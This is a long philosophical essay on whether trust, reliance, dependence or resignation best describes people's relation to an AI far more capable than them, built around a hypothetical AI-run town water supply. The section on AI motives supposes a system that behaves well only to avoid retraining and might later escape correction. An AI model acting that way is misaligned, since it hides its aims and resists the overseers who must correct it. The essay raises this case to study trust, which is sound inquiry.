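# Is trust the right concept for human relations with far more powerful AI?

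## Trust, reliance, dependence and resignation

Trust is the attitude of people who leave something they care about with someone else, confident that this person will look after it. As late as 1986, Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy. Much of the work since then has been on the distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. The word is now also standard in discussions of artificial intelligence, where governments issue guidelines on "trustworthy AI" and companies want the public to trust their systems. Nearly all of this discussion concerns systems that somebody can test, correct and switch off. A harder case is an AI system far more capable than the people who live with it, which they could not correct if it went wrong. People might be able to trust such a system, or they might only be able to rely on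 it, depend on it or resign themselves to it. These are four different relations, and people can have several of them with the same system at once.

A hypothetical town has a single water supply. At first, an electric pump draws the water from a borehole. When the town grows and the borehole turns salty, the council hires an engineer, who decides how much chlorine to add, which mains to mend first, and when to cut off the upper streets so that the hospital keeps its pressure. Later, an AI system takes over and does all of this better than the engineer did, drawing on distant reservoirs and adjusting the treatment from minute to minute. Nobody in the town can follow its decisions, and after a generation nobody could do the job in its place.

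### From reliance to trust

The townspeople rely on the pump. In the philosopher Richard Holton's widely used definition, to rely on something happening is to plan on it, to "work around the supposition that it will". This doesn't require certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out. A baker who starts her dough before drawing the water relies on the pump even if she doubts it and keeps two full buckets by the door. She relies on it whether the water comes because of a motor, a caretaker's habits or a caretaker's fear of being fired.

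Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else. Baier illustrates the difference with a shop where customers learn that somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. They may keep buying food there because they have nowhere else to shop, and count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They still rely on their fellow customers to leave the food alone, but they no longer trust them, because they are now counting on fear rather than goodwill. Baier's first definition of trust follows from this: "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. The town trusts the engineer in this sense because she could poison it (vulnerability), it gives her the keys anyway (acceptance), and people are confident that she won't do it (they don't expect ill will).

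Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance by asking whether a failure could count as a betrayal or only as a disappointment. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used his walks as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, so they were only relying on him. Since Kant was a person, the example shows that the distinction depends on what one counts on in the other party, not simply on whether that party is a person or a machine. If the town treats its engineer as a kind of pump, planning around her punctuality and her fear of the inspectorate, it relies on her without trusting her.

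On Baier's fuller analysis, trust also involves discretion. One person trusts another *with* a particular thing, and the trusted person has some freedom to decide how best to look after it. Even a child sent to post a letter has a little discretion, since his parent trusts him to bring it home if the mailbox is sealed, and not leave it on the ledge. Discretion has limits, and good intentions do not excuse overstepping them. In Baier's example, a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way.

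Those who have discretion can also disguise their abuse of it. A surgeon or plumber who does bad work can pass it off as an honest judgement that turned out badly. If the engineer skimps on water treatment and blames the taste on the drought, most of the town can't tell that the excuse is false. Nobody can follow the AI's reasons for its decisions, so nobody can use them to tell whether it has abused its discretion.

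The obvious remedy is to check, but checking can conflict with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, then secretly follows the friend's car the whole way. By that point the trust seems to have gone. But trust is compatible with a little monitoring and with planning for the worst. Parents who lend a teenager the car and buy extra insurance can still trust the teenager. Similarly, the council can keep a week's water in a tower and still trust the engineer, but a councillor who stands behind her all day with a testing kit does not trust her.

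People can decide to rely on something because relying is useful, but they can't decide to trust in the same way. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* presents this as a puzzle for any view on which trust contains reliance. In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Zac Cogley gives the example of a wife whose husband has had an affair. She may stop checking on him because the checking is wearing her out and upsetting the children. She has then entrusted the marriage to him but doesn't yet trust him, because she is gambling on his conduct without believing that he will be faithful. Likewise, a council can vote to put an engineer or an AI in charge of the waterworks, but it can't vote to trust either of them.

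### What trust adds

Philosophers agree much less about what the added factor is. Baier's answer was goodwill. In her early work, Karen Jones developed this view by adding that the trusted person must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Russell Hardin appealed instead to the trusted person's own interests: "You value the continuation of our relationship", and so you have reasons of your own to take my interests into account (*Trust and Trustworthiness*, 2002, quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). Katherine Hawley dropped motives and required a commitment instead. Cogley returned to goodwill but added that the trusted person must owe it.

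| Account | What trust adds to reliance | The town and its engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, early Jones) | An expectation that the other acts out of concern for the truster, or for what the truster cares about | She wants the townspeople to have safe water |
| Interest in the relationship (Hardin) | An expectation that the other takes the truster's interests on board so as to keep the relationship going | She wants to stay on as the town's engineer |
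| Commitment (Hawley) | A belief that the other has a commitment to do the thing and will do it, from whatever motive | She took on the job of supplying water |
| Owed goodwill (Cogley) | A belief that the other will show goodwill and that the truster has a claim to it | She owes the town her care |

People seem able to trust without assuming goodwill, which is a problem for the goodwill account of trust. In Onora O'Neill's example, a patient trusts a doctor purely for her professionalism. One can stretch "goodwill" to cover professionalism, conscientiousness and so on, but Jones came to think that this made it a "meaningless catchall" for having some positive motive or other, and she gave up the account.

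Hardin's account cannot distinguish trustworthiness from mere reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and respects nearly all of their interests to preserve it, so he meets Hardin's conditions. But the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. The account also requires the trusted party to want something from the relationship, and a far more powerful party may not.

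Hawley's best case for tying trust to commitment is a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who eats the leftovers relies on her, but has no grounds for complaint if one day there are none. If the two have made a habit of eating together and have discussed tomorrow's menu, a complaint starts to make sense, even if the colleague's feelings haven't changed. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample, in which an enlisted sailor is in the water after his ship has sunk. The rescuers had a commitment to save officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, and the sailor trusted the rescuers to break the commitment and pick up the drowning men. They kept it, and he felt betrayed. A defender of Hawley could reply that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to whoever was in most danger. They may have, but commitments that nobody has voiced or even wanted are poor guides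 to what people will do, so the reply makes Hawley's account less useful.

Cogley was responding to the example of the confidence trickster. The fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff could rely on a kind-hearted investor's goodwill to help him with a deal, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed when she said no, because she owed him nothing. That seems right, and it explains the absurdity better than goodwill alone could. But it doesn't settle when one person owes another goodwill, an objection Hawley pressed against all theories that explain trust by what we are entitled to expect of people. Cogley's clearest cases are friends, lovers and parents. The case of strangers in a library at night is much less clear, and one might say the same of a machine that has taken over the water supply.

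Some philosophers have concluded that there are several kinds of trust and that no single factor distinguishes trust from reliance. Others use "trust" in a less demanding sense. Paul Faulkner recognises a "predictive" trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will prove reliable, and which nobody can betray. People who say that they trust a bridge or their satnav probably mean something like this. It is clearer to call this reliance and to keep "trust" for cases with an expectation of goodwill or commitment, where failure can be a betrayal. That usage doesn't settle what trust adds to reliance, which matters for AI. A system might have a commitment, in the sense that it reliably fulfils a role others hold it to, without having concern for anybody. It might also have concern for people but no interest in keeping up a relationship with them.

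Unlike trust, trustworthiness is a property of the one trusted. It requires competence and, on most accounts, the right motive or commitment. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy, as Madoff's investors did, or distrust someone who is trustworthy, as when a town spends years suspecting an honest engineer of watering down the chlorine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust *justified* when, for instance, good evidence supports it, and *well-grounded* when its object is trustworthy. Trust in a crook can therefore be justified if he hides his fraud carefully. Similarly, a soothing voice on the helpline may raise the town's confidence in its AI without making the water any safer.

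### Dependence and resignation

Dependence is a fact about alternatives, not an attitude. The town depends on whatever runs its water if it can get water no other way, however people feel about it. A second borehole would end its dependence on the pump but might not change anyone's feelings. A town can also trust the engineer it employs without depending on her, if another good one is available.

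People who depend on someone can have very different attitudes toward that person. Zoë Fritz and Richard Holton (2018), in *Too much medicine*, note that people with no good alternative may rely on someone they don't trust. *Decision-Making of Older Patients in Context of the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, an interview study, looks at patients who thought that doctors should make the decisions, and distinguishes a "distrustful resigned" type from types who trusted their doctors. One man of 73, talking about a prostate operation, had given up asking questions because the doctors "won't do it differently anyway". A woman of 85, classed as trusting, would try what she was given and stop taking it if it disagreed with her. The resigned patients also went against advice, so neither following advice nor going against it shows whether a patient trusts the doctor. The two groups differ in what they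 expect of the doctor.

Resignation means going along with another's power because resistance seems useless, without expecting goodwill. It became a research topic through the study of online privacy. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow used the term to describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider this a rational response to surveillance and argue that ordinary corporate practices encourage it. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (2026), Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff extend the idea to "AI resignation", after workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German students aged 15 to 18. The students used ChatGPT and social media constantly, often with enthusiasm, but felt that AI was coming whatever they did. Some thought it was bad for them, and one said, "I think we're all just getting dumber".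 The workshops can't show how common the feeling is, but they do show that resignation can coexist with eager use, so a system's popularity is weak evidence that people trust it.

Resignation also differs from distrust. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), a study of online discussions, sorts attitudes into exploratory, cautious, sceptical and resigned. The sceptics doubted that the existing protections were good enough. The resigned contributors had largely stopped discussing protections and talked about how to adapt, because adoption was, as one put it, "inevitable as we progress as a civilization". Such a belief can be false, but acting on it can also make it true. If the townspeople are sure that they can't go back to life without the AI, they will let the old borehole silt up, and going back will become impossible. Siebold and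 colleagues similarly argue that the students' lowered expectations help to stabilise the arrangements that lowered them.

According to *About the Essence of Trust*, an article on health care, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that trust has no place where people are offered no choice. Baier thought that people without alternatives can still trust. Her main example was infants, though she granted that total dependence may equally produce despair. Her position fits the patients better, because they all needed a doctor but differed in how much they trusted. However, they still had some choice, since any of them could refuse a pill.

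### Overwhelming asymmetry

Most trust is between people of unequal power, so inequality alone tells us little about whether trust is the right concept. An overwhelming power asymmetry is a relation in which the weaker party cannot check, punish, refuse or leave the stronger one. The weaker party cannot *check* the stronger one if it can't find out in time whether the stronger one is behaving well. It doesn't always need to follow the stronger party's reasoning to find out. A town that understands nothing of its AI can still test its tap water, although this helps less if the harm takes twenty years to appear or the AI also runs the laboratory. The weaker party cannot *punish* if it can't impose a loss large enough to affect the stronger party's conduct. It cannot *refuse* if the stronger party's decisions take effect whether or not it consents. It cannot *leave* if it can't get what it needs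 elsewhere, which is dependence again.

All four conditions have to hold. The town with one borehole could not leave its pump, but the pump could not impose decisions on the town, and anybody could see whether it was running. Medicine is a better comparison because the stronger party has discretion. The doctor knows things that the patient doesn't and controls the tests and treatments. But as Fritz and Holton describe the relation, the patient can ask questions, get a second opinion, decline the treatment plan or go elsewhere. He can also sue, and Fritz and Holton list fear of litigation among the reasons doctors order scans they think unnecessary. None of the four conditions fully holds. Philosophers who use doctors as a model of trust between unequals are therefore using a relation that the weaker party can refuse or leave.

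Not leaving or checking means something different when people can do neither. Someone who trusts a friend to drive home could follow the car but chooses not to, whereas the town under its AI has no way to check. The stronger party, meanwhile, may have no use for trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell 2004) reports Hardin's example of a man holding a gun to another's head, who is so certain of what his victim will do that the question of trusting him never arises.

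At the end of 2026 no AI system stands in this relation to humanity as a whole. People can still refuse AI, since developers can withhold a model, restrict it, retrain it or switch it off. People can also stop using it, though this gets harder as organisations build their work around AI and lose the staff who once did that work by hand. The idea of punishment fits awkwardly, because retraining a model is closer to repair than to a penalty, and fines and lawsuits fall on the company. Even so, these measures give people plenty of ways to deter bad conduct or end it. The condition comes closest to holding for checking, because models now do work that many of the people relying on it cannot follow, and the available tests give only partial insight into why a model acts as it does. But people can still run the code, test the drug or have a computer verify the proof.

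For a single person, refusing or leaving is already hard. The German students felt that giving up the apps and chatbots meant falling behind in class or losing touch with friends, and a patient has little say over which software a hospital buys. But the power that constrains these people belongs mostly to schools, hospitals and technology companies, which other people can still regulate, sue or vote to change.

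## The case for speaking only of reliance on AI

If the power behind today's AI systems belongs mostly to companies and institutions, perhaps people should trust or distrust those institutions rather than the software. Several philosophers argue for this. They hold that people rely on AI much as the town relies on its pump, and that talk of trusting AI is a confusion that benefits the companies selling it.

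The argument became prominent in April 2019, when an expert group of the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. On this view, applying the word to software is a category mistake. Metzinger adds that an untrustworthy government with good, robust AI will simply behave unethically more effectively. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recommended Metzinger's article and was also disappointed by the guidelines.

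The European Union's proposed AI law built on the guidelines. Zanotti and Schiaffonati point out in *Keep Trusting* that a confused concept in the guidelines might therefore compromise the law's foundations too. But the charge of confusion needs an argument, because people often extend words to new things, and Metzinger himself speaks of untrustworthy corporations in the same passage.

### Ryan's argument

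Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, supplies the argument. The expert group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations that build and use it. Ryan has no quarrel with trusting organisations, but he denies that anyone can trust the technology. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. On every main account of trust, the truster is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it doesn't.
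2. The *rational* account adds nothing to this. Trust is a prediction, and the other party's motive doesn't matter.
3. The *affective* account, which is that of Baier and the early Jones, adds that the other party acts out of goodwill towards the truster.
4. The *normative* account adds that the other party acts out of a commitment to the truster and is a proper target of blame if it fails.
5. AI can satisfy the rational account. It can't satisfy the affective account, because it feels nothing, or the normative one, because it isn't morally responsible for what it does.
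6. The rational account describes reliance, not trust.
7. So people can rely on AI, but they can't trust it.

AI can easily meet the conditions in the first step. Ryan treats competence as an engineering problem, and notes that chess programs were inadequate in the early 1990s but no longer are. The vulnerability condition is even easier to meet, since AI can harm people who never chose to use it.

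For the sixth step, Ryan uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's variant of the employer example, in which the employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, the rational account implies that they trust him, but surely they don't. Ryan also borrows O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but needn't agree about whether to trust him. For example, former enemies sign peace treaties despite each other's records. The treaties are a weaker example than the employer, because the parties often arrange for inspectors as well.

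The fifth step is more open to doubt. Ryan accepts that engineers might program an AI to have motivational states, but denies that it could feel the satisfaction or suffering that comes from caring about something. Without such feelings, he thinks, nothing matters to the system, so the thought that someone is counting on it can't move it. He discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a future car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but Johnny-Bot refuses to drive through a red light and resists when Tavani tries to take over. Tavani feels let down but concedes that it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, since the robot's code left it no freedom to do anything else. That explanation fits a machine that follows rules its programmers wrote better than it fits a system that learned its behaviour in training, because nobody wrote down what such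 a system would do at the red light.

On the normative account, a trusted party also has to recognise when it should break trust. Ryan imagines promising to keep a friend's secret and then learning that the friend has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Going to the police would be right, and whoever goes should be able to answer for breaking the promise. Ryan thinks AI can't answer for its actions, so nobody can properly blame it.

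Ryan limits his claim to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he regarded general AI as speculative in 2020. The guidelines had the same limit. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that they kept superintelligence only in a footnote, which added that many of the experts found such risks unrealistic. General-purpose chatbots already fit Ryan's restriction poorly, and an AI system far more capable than people would fall outside it altogether. His argument about prediction still applies to such a system, since it concerns the meaning of trust and not the abilities of machines. His claims about feeling and responsibility would need a new defence.

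### What trust is for

In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), Pepijn Al reaches Ryan's conclusion by asking what trust does for people. He starts from the fact that people need one another's help, which makes them vulnerable. As he explains in a summary for general readers, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, trusting someone signals this dependence to them, and a trustworthy person takes that as an extra reason not to let the other person down. So trusting a friend with a secret makes the secret a little safer. But trusting a car does nothing to stop it breaking down, and YouTube's algorithm doesn't recommend better videos to people who trust it.

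This argument has an advantage over Metzinger's because it explains why people can trust some things that aren't human. A dog can respond to the trust people put in it, and so can a hospital, through its staff. Al says that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect. He accepts that many people feel trust towards AI, but argues that the feeling can't serve its usual function there.

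Chatbots complicate this. If a user types that her job depends on the answer and the chatbot takes more care as a result, something like Al's signal has worked. Al could reply that the chatbot is responding to a string of words and not to being trusted, since the same words would have the same effect if the user were lying. But a friend who keeps a secret for a confidence trickster is also responding to a liar's words. Al's argument requires that AI systems don't treat someone's dependence on them as a reason to act. Whether they do depends on how each system works, so the claim could be true of a route planner and false of a later system. Al seems to accept this, because he limits his conclusion to narrow AI and compares only "current" systems to cars.

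### Who answers for the failure

Ryan and Al both worry that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who make it. If a system can betray its users, then the system is to blame when something goes wrong, rather than its developers. Technology and Society's *AI vs "AI"* describes companies that market AI as trustworthy while also saying that its creators can't control it once it has been released.

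Andreas Matthias offered a philosophical version of that excuse in 2004, arguing that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash by saying the car had made its own decision. He argues that companies have a duty to make sure their products don't hurt people, and he would welcome it if this made them release products more cautiously. In his example of the auction site eBay, users rely on the algorithms and trust the company, so if an algorithm harms them, the company has let them down.

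This is persuasive about companies, but it doesn't show that trust in AI is impossible. One party can gain responsibility without another losing any. A hospital trusts its surgeons and still has to answer for them. Lawmakers could hold developers fully liable whatever philosophers decide about the word "trust". The worry is better understood as a reasonable warning about rhetoric, though Ryan and Al don't measure whether people blame companies less when they think of AI as trustworthy. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* also warns that the phrase may erode accountability, but predicts that people will keep using it.

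Trusting the developers instead of the AI also works less well as the AI becomes more powerful. While the town can still replace its system, suing the company that supplied it may get the water fixed. A generation later, the company may have closed, or its engineers may understand the system no better than the townspeople do. The developers could still be to blame for having built it. But Al's reason for trusting developers was that trust and blame can influence what they do, which by then would no longer affect the water.

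### Trust as a property of reliance

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also treats reliance as primary, but he keeps the word "trust" and gives it a new role. He thinks philosophers will never agree on what trust adds to reliance, so no account of AI should depend on it. In an earlier article, *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, he criticizes Ryan for applying expectations from human relationships to machines without justifying this.

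Ferrario begins with what people want from relying on AI. They want their reliance to be *appropriate*, which means following the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. They also want it to be *efficient*, so that it doesn't waste time and attention, and *calibrated*, so that they rely on the system because of what it can really do.

His main example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all rely on the system appropriately. But Bob checks its documentation against the latest research, interrupts other doctors on their rounds to get second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him a special interface. "You can never be too sure", he says. His colleagues get equally good results with much less effort, and it is natural to say they trust the system more.

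Ferrario turns this observation into a definition. Trust is a quantity that belongs to reliance, somewhat as speed belongs to movement. Wherever there is reliance there is some trust, and the only question is how much. The idea comes from Mariarosaria Taddeo's work on trust between artificial agents, and Ferrario had already helped Michele Loi to put it into mathematical form. Two things determine the amount:

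- *Monitoring* is what the user spends on overseeing the system and being ready to intervene. Other things equal, more monitoring means less trust.
- *Stakes* are what the user expects to gain from relying on the system, after allowing for possible losses. They depend on how confident the user is that the system will get it right. Other things equal, higher stakes mean more trust.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bob gains 10 from a correct reading and loses 40 from a wrong one. If he is 90% confident in the system, his expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If his confidence rises to 95%, his expected gain is 7.5. So his trust can grow even if hospital rules require the same checks as before. The hours Bob spends checking with his special interface lower his trust on that occasion, but what he learns may justify checking less next time.

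*Trustworthiness*, on this account, is whatever capability gives people reason to rely on the system with a high level of trust. For Bob's system this is mainly accuracy, together with features such as safety, robustness and transparency. Reliance is calibrated when this capability causes it. The proposal is attractive partly because researchers can test it. They could give some doctors a version of the system that explains its readings, and see whether appropriate reliance becomes more common with repeated use. Ferrario admits that nobody has yet validated the quantitative framework systematically, and that it still lacks an account of how people arrive at their degrees of confidence.

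The definition works well for Bob, who can choose how much to check, but much less well for people who have no such choice. The townspeople don't monitor their AI because they have no way to, yet the formula counts this towards high trust. The way the definition treats stakes is also a problem. A dying patient may take an untested drug because nothing else is left. If he thinks it has an even chance of working and he has nothing to lose, his expected gain is enormous, so his trust should be very high. But this is dependence, and perhaps desperation, rather than trust. People may have to rely on an AI system they don't trust, just as they may with a doctor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) acknowledges this, yet Ferrario's definition can count such people as trusting the system a great deal.

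Ferrario could answer that low confidence lowers the stakes, so a town expecting bad water would not count as trusting. That answer covers some cases of resignation, but not people who are sure that the AI is competent, expect no goodwill from it and have given up trying to control it. They would score very high on Ferrario's measure. The measure is useful for studying doctors and their software, where unchecked reliance usually reflects somebody's decision, but it doesn't distinguish trust from resignation, the distinction that matters most when the other party is much more powerful.

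### Trustworthy but not trusted

Ferrario considers it a gain when people check a system less, provided that the system deserves it, but Giacomo Zanotti considers less checking a danger. Zanotti argues that developers and regulators should aim for trustworthy systems and stop trying to get people to trust them. OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* summarises his thesis.

He has three reasons. Trust depends on many things that have little to do with whether a system deserves it. Some common ways of encouraging trust are ethically questionable. And people who trust a system may stop monitoring it, although many of its risks are unknown. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* gives an example that supports the first two. People may trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is involved in its decisions, even if that human has almost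 no effect on them. A company could therefore gain trust by hiring someone for a nominal role. Companies have a motive to do this, since computer scientists hope that trust will lead more people to use AI, as Everett notes in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

Zanotti's thesis doesn't depend on Metzinger's or Ryan's. In *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) reject the argument that trust requires human features that AI lacks. They say the argument assumes too much about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people, and about whether talk of trust in AI is literal. So Zanotti can accept that people can trust AI and still advise them not to.

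It can be right to withhold trust from something that deserves it, and organisations do this routinely. A charity with a scrupulously honest treasurer may still audit its accounts every year, because it can't be certain of her honesty and the next treasurer may be different. The audit doesn't wrong her, and the argument is stronger with AI, because people don't have to worry about offending a system such as an X-ray classifier.

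The advice assumes that monitoring is possible. Once a town can no longer check its AI, telling people not to trust it won't restore the checks. Zanotti's argument is stronger earlier, while the council still has its laboratory and is considering whether ten good years justify closing it.

### Whether an AI's motives matter

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of it is about motives, meaning whatever in a system leads it to pursue one outcome rather than another. Researchers try to train some motives in and look for others, such as a drive to avoid being retrained, that training might have produced by accident. This work seems strange if an AI system is just a machine like a pump.

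However, defenders of the reliance view can accept that AI systems have motives. Ryan did, and denied only that the systems feel anything. Reliance can also take motives into account. Ferrario quotes Holton's remark that someone may plan on another person's staying put "because you are motivated to stay there", and not merely because the person has no choice. The women in Potter's example rely on their employer's fear of the law. People could likewise rely on an AI's motives as they rely on the steel in a bridge, by finding out what those motives are and how far they can be depended on.

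This reply is right, but it requires a change in Ryan's position. He describes judgements of reliability as predictions based on past behaviour. Suppose two AI systems have each run a town's water faultlessly for ten years. One is disposed to protect the townspeople's health, while the other is disposed to avoid retraining and protects their health for that reason. Their records are identical and will stay so until the council can no longer retrain them. Baier's shoppers faced the same problem with the poisoner, since guards deter him only while they are there. Anyone who relies on an AI that might escape correction therefore needs to know why it behaves well.

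The reliance view moves close to the goodwill account of trust when a town plans on its AI's concern for people, because the town is then relying on something very like goodwill. Ryan would still say that the concern isn't real unless the system feels it, and that a failure would be a disaster but not a betrayal. He may be right. The disagreement would then be about consciousness and blame, and a researcher could look for the system's motive without settling either.

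### Bridges and agents

People can drive over a bridge without trusting it because engineers know what loads it can carry and how it is likely to fail. They can test it, and it behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. An agent more capable than its users is harder to predict. Someone who could predict every move of a much stronger chess player could play just as well. If reliance is reasonable only where prediction is possible, it might not be available where people would need it most.

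One reply is that prediction doesn't require understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, discuss a view that applies the same point to AI, called *computational reliabilism*, which holds that people may be justified in accepting a system's output if the process behind it reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can see inside it. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Baron's similar claim that a sound inductive basis can be enough for appropriate trust in AI that nobody can explain. The philosopher Fan thinks opacity rules such trust out.

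For a system like Bob's, Baron seems to have the stronger argument. A hospital can compare thousands of readings with later test results, and tomorrow's X-rays will be much like today's. But induction requires the tested cases to resemble the cases that matter, and that is doubtful when the agent can tell them apart. The town can test the AI only while it is still able to run tests, so none of those tests directly samples what the AI will do once the town has lost that ability.

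There may also be limits in principle. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) identifies a tension between three properties of an AI: being accurate, being trusted, and matching or exceeding human reasoning. "Trusted" here means only that people assume the AI is accurate, and the AI may decline to answer. To see how such a tension can arise, suppose a program asks the AI whether the program will ever stop, does the opposite of what the AI answers, and runs for ever if it gets no answer. Any answer would be false, so an accurate AI has to stay silent. A person who assumes the AI is accurate can work this out and so knows that the program will never stop, which the AI couldn't tell her. An AI could fail at puzzles like this and still be far more capable than people at nearly everything else, so they don't do much to make it predictable.

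People can often predict a result without predicting the steps. A beginner can't guess a grandmaster's next move but can be fairly sure of losing. This is a good basis for reliance, and people already use it with lawyers and surgeons. But it works because the beginner knows what the grandmaster is trying to do. If the grandmaster were trying to lose, or to prolong the game, her skill would make the result no easier to predict. Confidence in a highly capable AI's results would also depend on knowing its aims, unless people could check each result for themselves.

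Defenders of the reliance view have another strong answer. If people can't predict what an AI will do, relying on it is reckless, and calling the relation "trust" doesn't make it any safer. Such an AI should be kept out of use, just as an unpredictable bridge should be kept closed. This answer assumes that someone is still able to keep the AI out of use.

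## The case that AI can be trusted despite its power

People who can no longer keep an AI out of use still have to live with it, and they might be able to trust it. No single philosopher defends this position in full, but it combines two existing claims. The first, from recent work on trust in technology, is that the trusted party doesn't need a human mind, or perhaps any mind. The second, from Baier's writing about parents, children, husbands and wives, is that trust doesn't require equal power. The position needs both claims because an AI far more capable than people would be unlike them as well as more powerful.

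### Ropes, roads and other drivers

Rock climbers talk of trusting their ropes. Philosophers who tie trust to goodwill or commitment have to treat this as loose talk, since a rope has neither. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, takes it literally. He thinks one form of trust consists in not asking questions, and that it exists alongside the trust people place in one another's goodwill or commitments.

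Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. A climber who trusts her rope immediately accepts that it will hold, and she also brushes aside the question of whether she should accept this. Nguyen borrows this structure from Holton's work on willpower, in which someone who makes a resolution intends to do something and also intends not to let anything deflect her. The climber can still change her mind. A badly frayed rope will make her question whether it will hold, but it takes more to make her start questioning than it would take to sway her if she were still deciding. Someone can also trust a thing while having general doubts about it. A psychologist who studies how often memory fails still trusts her own memory, as long as she doesn't question her recollection of what she had for breakfast.

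Nguyen's best evidence that this attitude differs from reliance comes from his own car crash. After another driver swerved across a narrow country road and hit him head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill. But he could no longer drive without wondering about them, which he describes as a loss of trust. If he is right, one can rely on people, believe in their goodwill and still not trust them. A defender of Baier could answer that Nguyen had become frightened, and that frightened people can go on trusting, as nervous fliers trust the pilot. It is hard to say which description is better, but on either one he had lost something that reliance and a belief in goodwill don't supply.

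Nguyen accepts betrayal as the mark of trust. People can't check everything they use, so they let some things feed directly into their thoughts and actions, as their own hands and memory do. Someone whose memory starts to go may feel betrayed by it, even though no promise was broken. Nguyen would be annoyed if his bookshelf collapsed, but he would react more sharply if his car's steering failed, because he had been driving almost as though the car were part of him. He doesn't think a car deserves moral criticism. He thinks people feel betrayed when they lose part of themselves, or of something they belong to, and that this sense of loss is also much of what they feel when a friend betrays them.

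On this account, the town could trust even its water pump. A baker who keeps two full buckets by the door in case the pump fails only relies on it, while a neighbour who starts his dough without thinking about the water trusts it. The town could trust its AI in the same way, whatever the AI's motives, and even if it had none.

But a more capable AI might be harder to trust in this way. Nguyen notes that farmers rely on the weather but rarely speak of betrayal when it fails them. He suggests that they don't try to make the weather part of themselves because it so clearly has some agency of its own, whereas the ground is simple and a smartphone seems built to conform to its owner's wishes. An AI that makes plans, revises them and overrules the council would be more like the weather than the phone. People do let other agents into their thinking. Nguyen, for example, buys whatever his spouse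 has put on their shared shopping list, but he can do that because they are cooperating. Once people regard the AI as an agent, they have reason to ask whether it is cooperating with them, which is close to asking about its goodwill.

### Whether to widen the concept

Nguyen may have described a real attitude without showing that people should call it trust. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) asks which concept of trust it would be best for people to have, an approach philosophers call *conceptual engineering*. He thinks a good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of feelings such as betrayal, and explain what distrust is.

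He compares accounts that limit trust to agents with accounts that don't, and finds no clear winner. If trust means not questioning, Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would walk past, which blurs the useful distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them. But if people can trust only agents, we have no good way to distinguish using technology warily from building one's life around it. How people feel when something they depend on fails doesn't settle the matter either. Viehoff is only slightly annoyed when a student he trusted to attend an online meeting doesn't turn up, while a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert may feel badly let down.

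Ryan and Al fear that if the wider concept of trust spread among people who haven't thought about these questions, they would expect human qualities from AI and let companies escape responsibility. Viehoff replies that people could avoid this confusion either by not applying the word "trust" to AI or by learning to mean something else by it. He also cites evidence that people who think of AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy are no more likely to hold the systems fully responsible for what they do.

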